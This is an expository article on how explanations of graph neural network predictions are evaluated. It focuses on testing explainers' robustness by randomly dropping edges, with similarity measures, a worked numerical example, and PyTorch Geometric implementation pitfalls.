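# Testing graph explanations by randomly dropping edges

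## Graph neural networks and how their predictions are explained

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about networks, such as whether a molecule causes mutations in bacteria or what subject a paper in a citation network belongs to. An explainer takes a trained GNN and an input graph and returns relevance scores, which indicate how much each edge or node contributed to the prediction. One way to check an explainer is to delete edges at random, rerun the explainer on the thinned graph, and measure how much of the original pattern of relevance remains. The meaning of that measurement depends on how the GNN uses its edges and on what the explainer computes from them.

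### Message passing

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges that join pairs of nodes. In a molecule, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node $v$ has a feature vector $x_v$, a list of numbers that encode properties such as the atom's type and number of attached hydrogens. The nodes that share an edge with $v$ are its neighbours, $N(v)$.

A GNN works in rounds, or layers. Every node $v$ starts with the vector $h_v^{(0)} = x_v$, and each round replaces that vector with a new one. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, break a round into three steps. First, each neighbour $u$ sends $v$ a message $m_u$, computed from the two nodes' current vectors. Node $v$ then aggregates these messages into a vector $a_v$. Finally, an update function turns $a_v$ and the old $h_v$ into the new $h_v$. Training sets the weights in these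 functions, and the graph's edges determine which nodes send messages to which.

Three aggregation rules are common:

- Sum: $a_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_u$
- Mean: $a_v = \frac{1}{|N(v)|} \sum_{u \in N(v)} m_u$
- Degree-normalised: $a_v = \sum_{u \in N(v) \cup \{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\, m_u$, where $\tilde d$ is a node's number of neighbours plus one, because the rule counts each node as its own neighbour.

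The degree-normalised rule defines the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Thomas Kipf and Max Welling introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016). The sum rule is the basis of the graph isomorphism network (GIN), from *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018). That paper argues for the sum because a mean loses information. If all the neighbours are identical, a node with two neighbours and a node with three get the same mean but different sums.

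The rules also respond differently to a missing edge. Suppose $v$ has three neighbours and loses one. The sum rule leaves the other two messages unchanged, while the mean rule raises their weights from 1/3 to 1/2. Under the GCN rule, $\tilde d_v$ falls from 4 to 3, which raises the weight of each remaining neighbour's message by about 15 per cent. The weights at the other end of the lost edge change in a similar way.

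Edges matter more in some datasets than in others. On Cora, a citation network, Kipf and Welling's GCN classified 81.5 per cent of test papers correctly, against 55.1 per cent for a network that ignored the edges. On Pubmed the difference was smaller, at 79.0 per cent against 71.4.

After one round, $h_v$ depends on $v$ and its neighbours. After two rounds it also depends on the neighbours' neighbours, since their features were already inside the messages. A model with $L$ layers can therefore carry information to $v$ only from nodes at most $L$ edges away, the $L$-hop neighbourhood, and no message over a more distant edge reaches the prediction for $v$. (The GCN rule leaks slightly at the boundary. An edge leading outward from a node exactly $L$ hops away delivers nothing to $v$ in time, but it counts towards that node's degree and so alters the weight of a message that does arrive.)

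To classify a whole graph, the model pools the final vectors of all nodes, so every region can contribute to the prediction, but each vector still summarises only its node's $L$-hop neighbourhood. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, built a dataset that shows this limit. Each graph contains two identical house-shaped groups of nodes, and the label depends on how far apart they are. GIN models reached a mean accuracy of 0.62 with two layers and 1.00 with five.

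### Four kinds of explainer

In *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) sort the methods that explain single predictions into four groups by how each method obtains its scores.

**Gradients.** A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes a little. An edge is either there or not, so to get a gradient for it one multiplies its message by a gate $g_e$, sets the gate to 1, and computes $\partial f_c / \partial g_e$, where $f_c$ is the model's score for the predicted class. Without some such device an edge that has no features of its own receives no relevance at all, as Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019), in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*, pointed out. Plain gradients also suffer from saturation: where the output has levelled off, the gradient is near zero even for an edge that matters. Integrated Gradients deals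 with this by averaging the gradient while all the gates rise together from 0 to 1:

$$IG_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial g_e}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

These scores add up to the difference between the output with all edges open and the output with all of them shut.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).** LRP takes the output score itself and hands it back through the network, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If unit $i$ contributed $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ (its activation times the connecting weight) to unit $j$ in the next layer, then $i$ receives a matching share of $j$'s relevance:

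$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + b_j + \epsilon}\, R_j .$$

Here $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If $j$ has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb. A version for graphs, GNN-LRP, assigns relevance to walks, which are the routes that messages take from node to node. One can then combine the relevance of the walks into scores for edges.

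**Learned edge masks.** GNNExplainer gives every edge a random starting mask value between 0 and 1. It multiplies the edges by these values, runs the GNN on the result, and adjusts the mask step by step to keep the prediction close to the original, with a penalty that keeps the mask small. It fits a new mask for each graph. PGExplainer instead trains one small network across many graphs. For each edge, that network takes the vectors of the two end nodes and outputs the probability that the edge belongs in the explanation.

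Surrogate methods collect examples from around the input, record what the GNN predicts for them, and fit a simpler model, the surrogate, to the results. GraphLIME fits a sparse regression over the features of nearby nodes, while PGM-Explainer perturbs node features at random and fits a Bayesian network. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), a chemistry benchmark, notes that such explanations are faithful to the surrogate and may degrade where it cannot mimic the GNN.

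Explanation methods can disagree even on a toy problem. Baldassarre and Azizpour trained a GNN on graphs of people in which a sick person infects a neighbour unless the link between them is virtual or the neighbour is immune. They then used several methods to explain the model's prediction that one healthy person would fall ill. The plain gradient assigned high relevance to the person's own state, since being sicker at the start would have raised the score. A variant that discards negative gradients assigned high relevance to the sick neighbour but very little to the connecting edge. LRP assigned positive relevance to both the sick neighbour and the non-virtual edge, and negative relevance to the person's initial health. The results differ because the methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to change in the same way when an edge is removed.

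Some explainers also return different scores when run again on the same input. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) ran eight methods repeatedly to test this in *Measuring What Matters*. The five gradient-based methods and LRP returned the same scores every time. Scores varied for GNNExplainer and for GraphMask, which learns a separate edge mask for each layer. On a scale where 1 means identical, GNNExplainer's edge scores averaged between 0.96 and 0.99 across four types of task, and GraphMask's between 0.80 and 0.89.

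Those figures for GNNExplainer come from comparing whole vectors of scores, but users mostly look at the top of the ranking. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) compared explanations of size ten from three separate runs of GNNExplainer on the same model and found a Jaccard index (the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union) of around 0.5, which means that two lists of ten share six or seven entries. Di Mauro and colleagues likewise got weakly correlated rankings from many restarts on the same graph, and in a pilot even 1,600 optimisation steps did not make the rankings stable. Any test that compares two explanations has to allow for this noise floor, the difference between two runs on an unchanged graph.

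PGExplainer was not among the eight. Its randomness comes mainly from training. Once trained, its network gives the same edge probabilities every time, but a second training run may produce a different network. Among the surrogate methods, PGM-Explainer depends on random draws, whereas GraphLIME uses all the nodes within reach instead of sampling.

### Faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually used, whether or not it looks plausible to a person. The two usual measures both alter the graph and watch the prediction. Let $S_i$ be the explanation of graph $G_i$, $y_i$ the class the model predicted, and $f(\cdot)_{y_i}$ the probability it gives that class. Over $N$ graphs,

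$$\text{Fidelity}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[ f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(G_i \setminus S_i)_{y_i} \right], \qquad \text{Fidelity}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[ f(G_i)_{y_i} - f(S_i)_{y_i} \right].$$

Fidelity+ measures the drop when the explanation is removed from the graph. A higher value is better because it means the prediction depended on the explanation. Fidelity− measures the drop when only the explanation is kept, so a lower value is better because it means the explanation was enough for the prediction. Papers use these names inconsistently, so it helps to check the formula in each one. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) calls Fidelity+ "sufficiency", a name that most authors reserve for Fidelity−, and *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) swaps the two definitions.

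Fidelity+ and Fidelity− are hard to interpret without a random baseline. Yuan and colleagues computed both on BA-2Motifs, a set of synthetic graphs, with explanations that covered 30 per cent of each graph. Random selections scored 0.49 on Fidelity+ and 0.54 on Fidelity−, so deleting an arbitrary 30 per cent of a graph lowered the model's predicted probability by about 0.5. SubgraphX, which searches for an influential connected piece of the graph, scored 0.86 and 0.07. GNNExplainer scored 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as random selection, though on another benchmark, BA-Shapes, it clearly beat the random baseline on both measures.

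Removing part of a graph can make it off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the model's training data. The prediction may then drop more because the input is unusual than because the removed part was important. For this reason, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) uses fidelity, which measures such changes in the prediction, only to compare methods under one shared protocol.

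Removing an edge can mean two things. One can delete the edge and let the GNN recompute its aggregation weights, or keep the edge and set its message to zero, which leaves the other weights unchanged. Both give the same result under GIN's sum rule. Under the mean rule, if a node loses two of three neighbours, the remaining message has weight 1 if the edges are deleted and 1/3 if their messages are set to zero. Di Mauro and colleagues built edge rankings with each kind of removal and scored every ranking under both. In nine of the 11 usable combinations of dataset and model in which the weights depend on the edges, each ranking scored higher under the kind of removal that had produced it. A fidelity score therefore depends on how edges are removed as well as on the ranking.

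### Why the true explanation is rarely known

An alternative is to compare an explanation with the correct one, but the correct one is rarely known for real data. Chemists know that carbon rings with certain nitrogen groups can make a molecule mutagenic, but a GNN trained to predict mutagenicity may rely on something else. Agarwal and colleagues point out that several rationales may each suffice for the right label when the model has learned only one of them, or the model may predict badly for reasons that match no rationale. Scoring explanations against the chemists' answer would then penalize an explainer that describes the model correctly.

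To test explainers, researchers build graphs for which the correct explanation is known. They generate a random base graph, attach a small pattern called a motif, and let the motif determine the label. In BA-Shapes, the base has 300 nodes, the motif is a five-node "house", and the model must predict whether a node is in the base or at a particular position in a house. In BA-2Motifs, the model must predict whether a whole graph contains a house or a five-node cycle. Agarwal and colleagues' generator, ShapeGGen, labels each node by how many motifs touch its immediate neighbourhood, and outputs the edges that count as the true explanation. An explainer's accuracy is the overlap between its top-scored edges and those in the known explanation.

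A planted motif is a feature of the data, and a GNN may not use all of it. For example, a house motif is a square with a triangular roof, six edges in all. If the base graph contains no triangles, a GNN could tell houses from cycles by the triangle's three edges alone, and an explainer that reported only those edges would get a Jaccard index of 0.5 against the full motif. Yuan and colleagues treat motifs as reasonable approximations of the truth, which seems fair. Nerini and colleagues go further and argue that explanations should be judged against the model's behaviour rather than an external ground truth, so their benchmark doesn't use one. Anyone who works with real or proprietary graphs lacks a ground truth anyway.

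### Three uses of edge removal

Fidelity and structural robustness are tests that need no ground truth. Structural robustness is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when edges change. Both tests involve removing edges, as does a training technique called DropEdge, so the three are easy to confuse.

| Use | Which edges go | When | What one looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| DropEdge | A random share, redrawn repeatedly | During training | How well the trained model predicts |
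| Faithfulness | Those the explainer scored highest | After training | The model's output before and after |
| Structural robustness | A random share | After training | The explanation before and after |

DropEdge is a regulariser that randomly removes edges from the training graphs so that a model does not rely too heavily on particular ones. It does not involve an explainer, but it exposes the model to graphs with missing edges before anyone tests the model's explanations on such graphs.

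The other two are harder to keep apart, because some faithfulness measures also use random removal. Nerini and colleagues delete edges in order of score and compare the resulting fall in the output with the fall when edges are deleted in random orders. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) tests sufficiency by randomly changing the part of the graph outside the explanation, including by removing edges. In both cases, the explainer produces its explanation before any edges are deleted, and the test measures the model's prediction.

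A robustness test runs the explainer on the original graph and again on an altered version, then compares the two explanations. Yuan and colleagues also require that the alteration leave the model's prediction unchanged, because an explanation should change when the prediction does. The same test works for other kinds of explanation. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to counterfactual explanations, which are sets of edge changes that would alter the model's prediction. The paper reports the Jaccard index between the changes proposed before and after noise is added to the graph.

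## How the edge-dropping test is run

The test takes a trained GNN, an explainer, a set of graphs and a dropping probability $p$, the chance that any given edge is dropped in one draw. The procedure leaves several choices open, and published tests differ on them. In the four-edge example below, one such choice changes the score from 1 to 0.52.

### The procedure

For one graph $G$:

1. Run the GNN on $G$ and note the predicted class $c$. Run the explainer to get a relevance score $s_e$ for every edge $e$.
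2. For each edge, draw a mask value $m_e$ that is 1 with probability $1-p$ and 0 with probability $p$. Remove the edges with $m_e = 0$ to get the reduced graph $G'$.
3. Optionally, run the GNN on $G'$ and discard the draw if the predicted class is no longer $c$.
4. Run the explainer on $G'$, again for class $c$, to get new scores $s'_e$.
5. Compute the similarity between $s$ and $s'$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $M$ draws and average the results. Then average over graphs and compute a confidence interval.

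Each edge is dropped independently in step 2, so the number of lost edges varies. A molecule with 30 bonds loses three on average at $p = 0.1$, but about 4 per cent of the time it loses none ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.042$), and a deterministic explainer then scores a perfect 1. Removing a fixed share of the edges can avoid this.

Many published tests make changes other than dropping edges. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced an explainer called RCExplainer, adds noise to the node features and both adds and deletes edges. Its noise level is the percentage of nodes and edges modified. Yuan and colleagues attach two extra nodes near the node whose prediction they explain, without deleting anything. Scores from such tests are weak evidence of how an explainer would perform under edge loss alone.

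The filter in step 3 is common. The RCExplainer paper applies it, and *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* includes it in the definition of consistency, which covers only minor structural changes that don't change the prediction. However, discarding draws can bias the average.

If the filter is skipped, software that explains whatever class the model currently predicts would explain one class on $G$ and another on some of the reduced graphs, so step 4 should use a class $c$ fixed in advance. An explainer with a trained component, such as PGExplainer, should keep the same trained network for both runs, since retraining would add its own variation. When the GNN classifies single nodes, the test should cover only edges close enough to the node to affect its prediction. More distant edges score zero in both explanations, and some similarity measures count that as agreement.

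Step 4 also takes most of the computing time. On molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset, the RCExplainer paper measured 0.01 seconds per explanation for PGExplainer, 1.2 for GNNExplainer and 77.8 for SubgraphX. A test with 100 graphs and 20 draws per graph needs 2,100 explanations. At those speeds it would take 21 seconds with PGExplainer, 42 minutes with GNNExplainer and 45 hours with SubgraphX.

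The confidence interval in step 6 has to respect the fact that draws from the same graph resemble one another. Let $\sigma_G$ be the standard deviation of the true average score from graph to graph, and $\sigma_D$ the standard deviation from draw to draw within a graph. With $n$ graphs and $M$ draws each, the standard error of the overall mean is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_G^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{nM}} .$$

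Suppose $\sigma_G = 0.15$, $\sigma_D = 0.10$, $n = 50$ and $M = 10$. The 95 per cent interval is about ±0.042. Treating the 500 comparisons as independent would give ±0.016, which is far too narrow. Raising $M$ to 100 leaves the interval at ±0.042, so after the first few draws, adding graphs is a better use of computing time than adding draws.

All of this describes one trained model. A claim about GCNs in general requires training several models and computing the interval across them. In their study of edge removal, Di Mauro and colleagues average over graphs within each model, then over depths within each training seed, and resample only the ten seeds.

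A plain average is the natural choice in step 6, but some papers use another method. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) weights each perturbed explanation by a reward for its quality, so poor ones contribute little. This is reasonable for checking whether the good explanations agree, but it hides a failure the test could otherwise detect, where an explainer does well on the full graph and badly on the reduced ones.

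Finally, one should run the whole procedure once with $p = 0$ to measure the noise floor. It was large for GNNExplainer in the RCExplainer paper's experiments too.

### Measures of similarity

*Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) calls an explanation stable if its distance from the explanation of a slightly perturbed input is below a tiny constant. The definition works with any distance, so whoever runs the test has to choose one. The table lists five common measures, all written so that higher means more similar. Its last column gives each measure's score for two long masks filled with independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

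| Measure | Computation | What it ignores | Two random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised L1 | Scale each explanation to sum to 1, add up the absolute differences, halve the total and subtract it from 1 | The total amount of relevance | 0.67 |
| Cosine | $\sum_e s_e s'_e$ divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths | The total amount of relevance, and in practice most changes among small scores | 0.75 |
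| Spearman | Correlation between the two rankings | The sizes of the scores | 0 |
| Top-$k$ Jaccard | Edges in both top-$k$ lists, divided by edges in either | The order within the top $k$ and everything below it | Depends on $k$ and the number of edges |
| AUC | Chance that an edge from the original top $k$ outscores an edge from outside it in the new explanation | The sizes of the scores and the order within each group | 0.5 |

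The random-mask column matters most for cosine. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) uses cosine to measure stability when no ground truth is available, and gives its range as −1 to 1. But learned edge masks contain no negative numbers, so their cosine cannot fall below 0. For unrelated masks, it is roughly the squared mean of the scores divided by their mean square. For uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, that is $\frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$. The chance level is lower for masks with most entries near zero. A cosine of 0.8 may therefore be well above chance or barely above it, depending on how sparse the masks are. An easy way to estimate the chance level is to shuffle the scores of one explanation and recompute the cosine.

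Averaging the L1 difference over all edges can also overstate robustness on large graphs. *From Graphs to Gradients* (Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as 1 minus the mean absolute difference between scores, and applies it to noisy sensor readings from a water-treatment testbed. Suppose the same formula were used on edge scores that sum to 1. With 100 edges, the absolute differences add up to at most 2, so their mean is at most 0.02, and even two explanations with no edge in common would score 0.98.

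Top-$k$ Jaccard is closest to what a user sees, but it has a sharp cut-off. If the tenth and eleventh edges have almost equal scores and swap places, the index falls as much as it would for any other replacement of one edge. The index expected by chance also falls as graphs grow. For two random lists of ten edges, it is about 0.2 in a graph with 30 edges and about 0.05 in one with 100. *GNNX-BENCH* found lower stability on IMDB-B, a dataset of dense social graphs, and attributes it to the larger number of edges that an explainer has to search. The lower chance level may account for some of the gap.

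The RCExplainer paper uses AUC, the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve. It treats the original top eight edges as the correct answer and measures how well the new scores pick them out. Swapping the two explanations can change the result. AUC also requires a score for every edge, so the paper left SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer out of the comparison.

*On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* compares explanations using the Fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total mismatch in node features and connections across all ways of matching one explanation's nodes to the other's. If an explanation moves to an identical motif elsewhere in the graph, the distance is zero.

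Where the true explanation is known, Yuan and colleagues compare the explanations' accuracies instead of the explanations themselves. They perturb each input ten times, average the change in accuracy, and take the absolute value as the stability score. This score can miss large changes in the explanation. Suppose an explainer finds three of a motif's six edges on the original graph and the other three on the perturbed one. Its accuracy is the same both times, although the two explanations share no correct edge. Gains and losses in accuracy across the ten perturbations can also cancel out, because the absolute value comes after averaging.

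An explainer's output format can also affect the result. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* compares methods that return a connected piece of the graph with the mask-based methods GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, whose top-scored edges may be scattered. According to the paper, scattered selections agree with each other less, which lowers the mask-based methods' stability for reasons mostly unrelated to the quality of their scores.

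### A worked example

Suppose a node averages the values of four neighbours, which are 4, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 2. Let each edge's relevance be the amount it adds to that average, so the relevances are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Dropping a neighbour of value 1 raises the weight of each of the remaining three from 1/4 to 1/3, so their relevances grow by a third, to 1.33, 0.67 and 0.33. If only the surviving edges are compared, the cosine is 1, because the proportions between their relevances have not changed. If the dropped edge is kept in the comparison with a new score of zero, the cosine is 0.977.

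Dropping the neighbour of value 4 has the same effect on the survivors. Their relevances again grow by a third and their cosine is again 1. But the zero-filled cosine falls to 0.522, because the missing edge carried half of the original relevance. The other measures follow the same pattern. On surviving edges, each of them gives 1 in both cases (provided that ties between the equal neighbours are broken the same way each time). With zeros for dropped edges, they give:

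| Measure, zero-filled | Neighbour of value 1 dropped | Neighbour of value 4 dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised L1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Cosine | 0.977 | 0.522 |
| Spearman | 0.949 | −0.333 |
| Top-2 Jaccard | 1 | 1/3 |
| AUC ($k = 2$) | 1 | 0.5 |

The original top two edges were those to the neighbours with values 4 and 2. The new top two are those to the neighbour with value 2 and one of the neighbours with value 1. The lists share one of three distinct edges, so the Jaccard index falls to 1/3.

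Whenever the survivors keep their proportions, as they do here, the zero-filled cosine is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{e\ \text{kept}} s_e^2}{\sum_{e} s_e^2}} ,$$

which depends only on the original scores and on which edges the draw removed. The explainer's behaviour on the reduced graph doesn't enter into it. An explainer that scored every remaining edge perfectly would still get 0.522 when the draw hit the most important edge, and the dropping probability therefore limits the score that any explainer can attain.

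This is a good reason to score surviving edges when the aim is to judge the explainer. Zero-filling has some merit, since a person who receives the new explanation sees a list without its former top entry, which is a large change to them, but the draw caused that change. A sensible compromise is to report the similarity on surviving edges along with the share of the original relevance that the dropped edges carried. For a top-$k$ measure, one should remove the dropped edges from the original ranking before picking its top $k$. Otherwise, the two lists will differ in ways that no explainer could prevent.

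Scoring only the remaining edges requires a measure that ignores total relevance. With the unscaled formula of Evangelatos and colleagues, the remaining edges score 0.81 after losing a neighbour of value 1 and 0.89 after losing the neighbour of value 4. Losing the most important edge appears to matter less only because the remaining edges then have smaller relevance values, so growing by a third changes them by smaller amounts.

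The label filter discards draws that change the model's predicted label. In the example, suppose the model predicts "positive" when the average exceeds 1.5. Without a neighbour of value 1, the average is 2.33 and the label stays the same. Without the neighbour of value 4, it is 1.33 and the label changes, so the filter discards that draw and leaves its 0.522 out of the average across draws.

Even closely related measures give different numbers for the same change. For repeated runs on an unchanged graph, Nerini and colleagues use $1 - \lVert \hat s_1 - \hat s_2 \rVert_2 / 2$, where $\hat s_1$ and $\hat s_2$ are the two explanations after normalisation. If normalisation means scaling to length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.977 becomes 0.893 on this scale. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* therefore compares stability values only within a single similarity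 index, and comparing figures from papers that use different indices would be unwise.

### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

In the example, the relevances of the remaining edges grew because the code deleted the edge and the node recomputed its average over three neighbours. If the code only sets the edge's message to zero, the node still divides by four and the other relevances don't change.

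Cosine is the same for these cases in the example because the weights of all surviving edges grow by the same factor. In a larger graph, they grow by different factors. Suppose two nodes each average neighbours of value 4, 2, 1 and 1, and the model adds the two averages. Deleting an edge to one neighbour of value 1 increases the weights of three of the seven surviving edges by a third and leaves the other four unchanged, so the cosine on surviving edges falls to 0.990. Silencing the edge instead keeps the cosine at 1. The difference is small for a single edge, but a draw that removes many edges changes many weights by different factors.

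To study faithfulness, Di Mauro and colleagues built one edge ranking with structural removal and another with message removal, then tested each ranking under both kinds of removal. They computed the rankings using Integrated Gradients, with a gate on every edge. In the structural version, the gate acts before the model computes its edge weights, so closing it also changes the weights of other edges. In the message version, the gate acts on the finished message. The tests removed each ranking's top edges in steps of 10 per cent, up to half of all edges. They measured the area under the curve of the fall in the predicted class's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

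The experiment covered nine datasets and three kinds of GNN: GIN, GCN and GATv2, which weights neighbours by learned attention. For each combination the researchers trained 40 models, with ten random seeds at each of four depths, and explained up to 50 test graphs per model. A selection of the results for GCN and GATv2:

| Dataset and model | Structural ranking's lead when edges are deleted | Message ranking's lead when messages are silenced |
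|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 |

In the first three rows, each ranking outperformed the other on the test that matched its construction, which is the usual pattern. The last two rows are the only exceptions among the 11 usable combinations. On Synth-Dist, the dataset with two houses at varying distances, the message ranking did better even when edges were deleted. On BA-2Motifs, the pattern depended on the depth of the model. GIN served as a control because deletion and silencing are equivalent for it. The largest gap between the two tests on any GIN combination was about 0.00001, which is rounding error.

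The results were less clear for GNNExplainer. Each of the two kinds of mask did better than the other on its matching test in only four of the 11 combinations. The researchers treat this part as exploratory because GNNExplainer's results varied so much between restarts.

This study did not include rerunning the explainer after removing edges, so its figures don't directly measure structural robustness, but the mechanism still applies. Di Mauro and colleagues prove that when a layer adds up weighted messages, the difference between deletion and silencing in the first layer comes entirely from the new weights of the surviving messages. An edge-dropping test compares the scores of exactly these surviving edges, so a report of a test on GCN or GATv2 should state how the code removed edges.

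Users of common software can mix the two kinds of removal without noticing. In PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for GNNs, GNNExplainer's mask multiplies each message after the weights have been computed, which resembles silencing, while the library's function for randomly dropping edges deletes them. A test that uses both tools therefore builds the explanations with one kind of removal and perturbs the graph with the other.

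Deletion is still appropriate for questions about missing relations, such as unrecorded links in a social network, while silencing suits questions about how information flows inside the model. Both can put the model in unfamiliar conditions, since deletion can produce chemically implausible molecules and silencing can produce internal states that never occurred in training.

When edges are deleted, the test must also specify whether to keep nodes that have lost all their edges. An isolated node that is kept still contributes its own features to the pooled vector from which the model classifies the graph, while removing the node changes that vector for a reason unrelated to message passing. *GInX-Eval* (2023), a faithfulness test that fine-tunes the GNN on graphs with missing edges, removes explanatory edges in a way that also reduces the number of nodes.

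### Dropping one direction or both

GNN software usually stores an undirected edge between $u$ and $v$ as two directed edges, $u \to v$ and $v \to u$, because messages flow both ways. Random dropping can remove the pair together or treat each direction separately. If each direction is dropped independently with probability $p$, an edge keeps both directions with probability $(1-p)^2$, loses both with probability $p^2$ and loses exactly one with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.1$, these probabilities are 81, 1 and 18 per cent, so nearly all the affected edges still carry messages in one direction.

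Dropping the two directions of an edge separately removes the same number of messages on average as dropping them together, but it can leave edges that carry messages in only one direction. A bond like this has no chemical meaning, and a model trained on ordinary molecules has never processed one. It is also unclear whether such an edge counts as kept when comparing explanations. Dropping both directions together avoids these problems. Separate draws make sense when the relation itself has a direction, as when one paper cites another.

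In their main analysis, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed each direction of an edge separately. When they joined the two directions and added their scores, each ranking won its matching test in all 11 combinations instead of nine. GCN on BA-2Motifs, which had shown no reliable effect, now showed a clear one.

The reference page for PyTorch Geometric's `torch_geometric.utils` lists `p=0.5`, `force_undirected=False` and `training=True` as the defaults for `dropout_edge`. Using any of these defaults in a robustness test without checking it first is risky.

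With `p=0.5`, the function removes half of all directed edges on average, which is a substantial structural change. With `force_undirected=False`, it randomly decides whether to drop each direction of an edge separately. The reference page illustrates this on a chain of four nodes, 0–1–2–3. After one call, the middle edge is intact, but the edge between 0 and 1 carries messages only towards 1, and the edge between 2 and 3 only towards 3. With `force_undirected=True`, the function drops or keeps both directions together.

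When the `training` setting is `False`, the function returns the graph unchanged without raising an error. This can happen by accident because programmers often pass a model's own training flag to dropout functions, and that flag is off during evaluation, when explainers are run. Any deterministic explainer would then appear perfectly robust at every value of $p$. Counting the edges before and after the call is enough to catch this.

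The function also returns a record of which edges it kept. By default, this is a mask of true and false values in the original order. With `force_undirected=True`, it is a list of positions, and the edges come back in a new order, with one direction of every surviving edge first and the reverse directions after. The tests in PyTorch Geometric's source code show that both directions of an edge then have the same position number, so using these numbers to look up the original relevance scores would assign the score of $0 \to 1$ to $1 \to 0$ as well. Adding up the two directions' scores for each undirected edge in both explanations, before comparing the explanations, removes the problem.

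## The view that a good explanation should survive random edge loss

On this view, an explanation is poor if it changes substantially when a few random edges are removed but the prediction stays the same. *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* presents this kind of consistency as a key requirement for explaining GNNs in high-stakes settings. The arguments for the view concern how people use explanations, the gaps in real graphs, and a weakness in how some explainers fit their scores. The test also needs no ground truth, so anyone with a trained model can run it.

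### Similar inputs, similar reasons

People usually want an explanation to apply to more than one exact input. Suppose a bank uses a GNN on a graph that links customers with similar payment histories. The model predicts that one customer will default, and the explainer gives most of the relevance to her links to two earlier defaulters. Then a link to a third customer is lost from the database. The prediction stays the same, but most of the relevance now falls on two different links. The bank would struggle to justify its decision with either explanation, because its stated reason would depend on a record that did not affect the prediction.

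The idea is older than its use on graphs. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola, in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), applied it to images and tabular data. They measured the largest change in an explanation $E$ relative to the change in the input, over all inputs $x'$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original input $x$:

$$L(x) = \max_{\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert} .$$

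*Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced RCExplainer, takes its notion of robustness from *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019), a study of image models by Amirata Ghorbani, Abubakar Abid and James Zou. They found that changes people could not see in an image could produce a very different explanation while leaving the predicted label the same. They searched for changes that would harm the explanations, which is a harsher test than random loss.

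An edge is either present or absent, so a graph's structure cannot change by a tiny amount, as an image can when a pixel becomes 1 per cent brighter. A node with four neighbours that loses one edge loses a quarter of its incoming messages. On graphs, "similar input" therefore has to mean that few edges changed and that the model's prediction stayed the same.

*On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* reports that current explainers perform poorly when measured by this standard, and concludes that the field needs more reliable ones. A sceptic could reply that the requirement is too strict. Deciding between these readings requires knowing why explanations change, and the other arguments for the test are relevant to that question.

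### Gaps in real graphs

Most real graphs are incomplete. A protein network contains only the interactions that someone has looked for and detected, and a social network contains only the ties that people formed on one platform. Suppose two laboratories each detect 80 per cent of the interactions in a cell, independently of each other. Of the interactions that at least one laboratory detects, only two-thirds appear in both networks ($0.64 / 0.96$). If an explainer's top edges differ completely between the two networks, they depend more on which interactions each laboratory happened to detect than on the biology of the cell.

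Researchers cannot restore the undetected edges, but they can drop some of the detected ones at random to see how sensitive an explanation is to such losses. This resembles the bootstrap in statistics, which resamples the data to estimate how much a result would vary between samples. The match is imperfect because the test examines sparser graphs than either laboratory produced. Dropping 20 per cent of the edges from a network that is 80 per cent complete leaves 64 per cent of the true edges.

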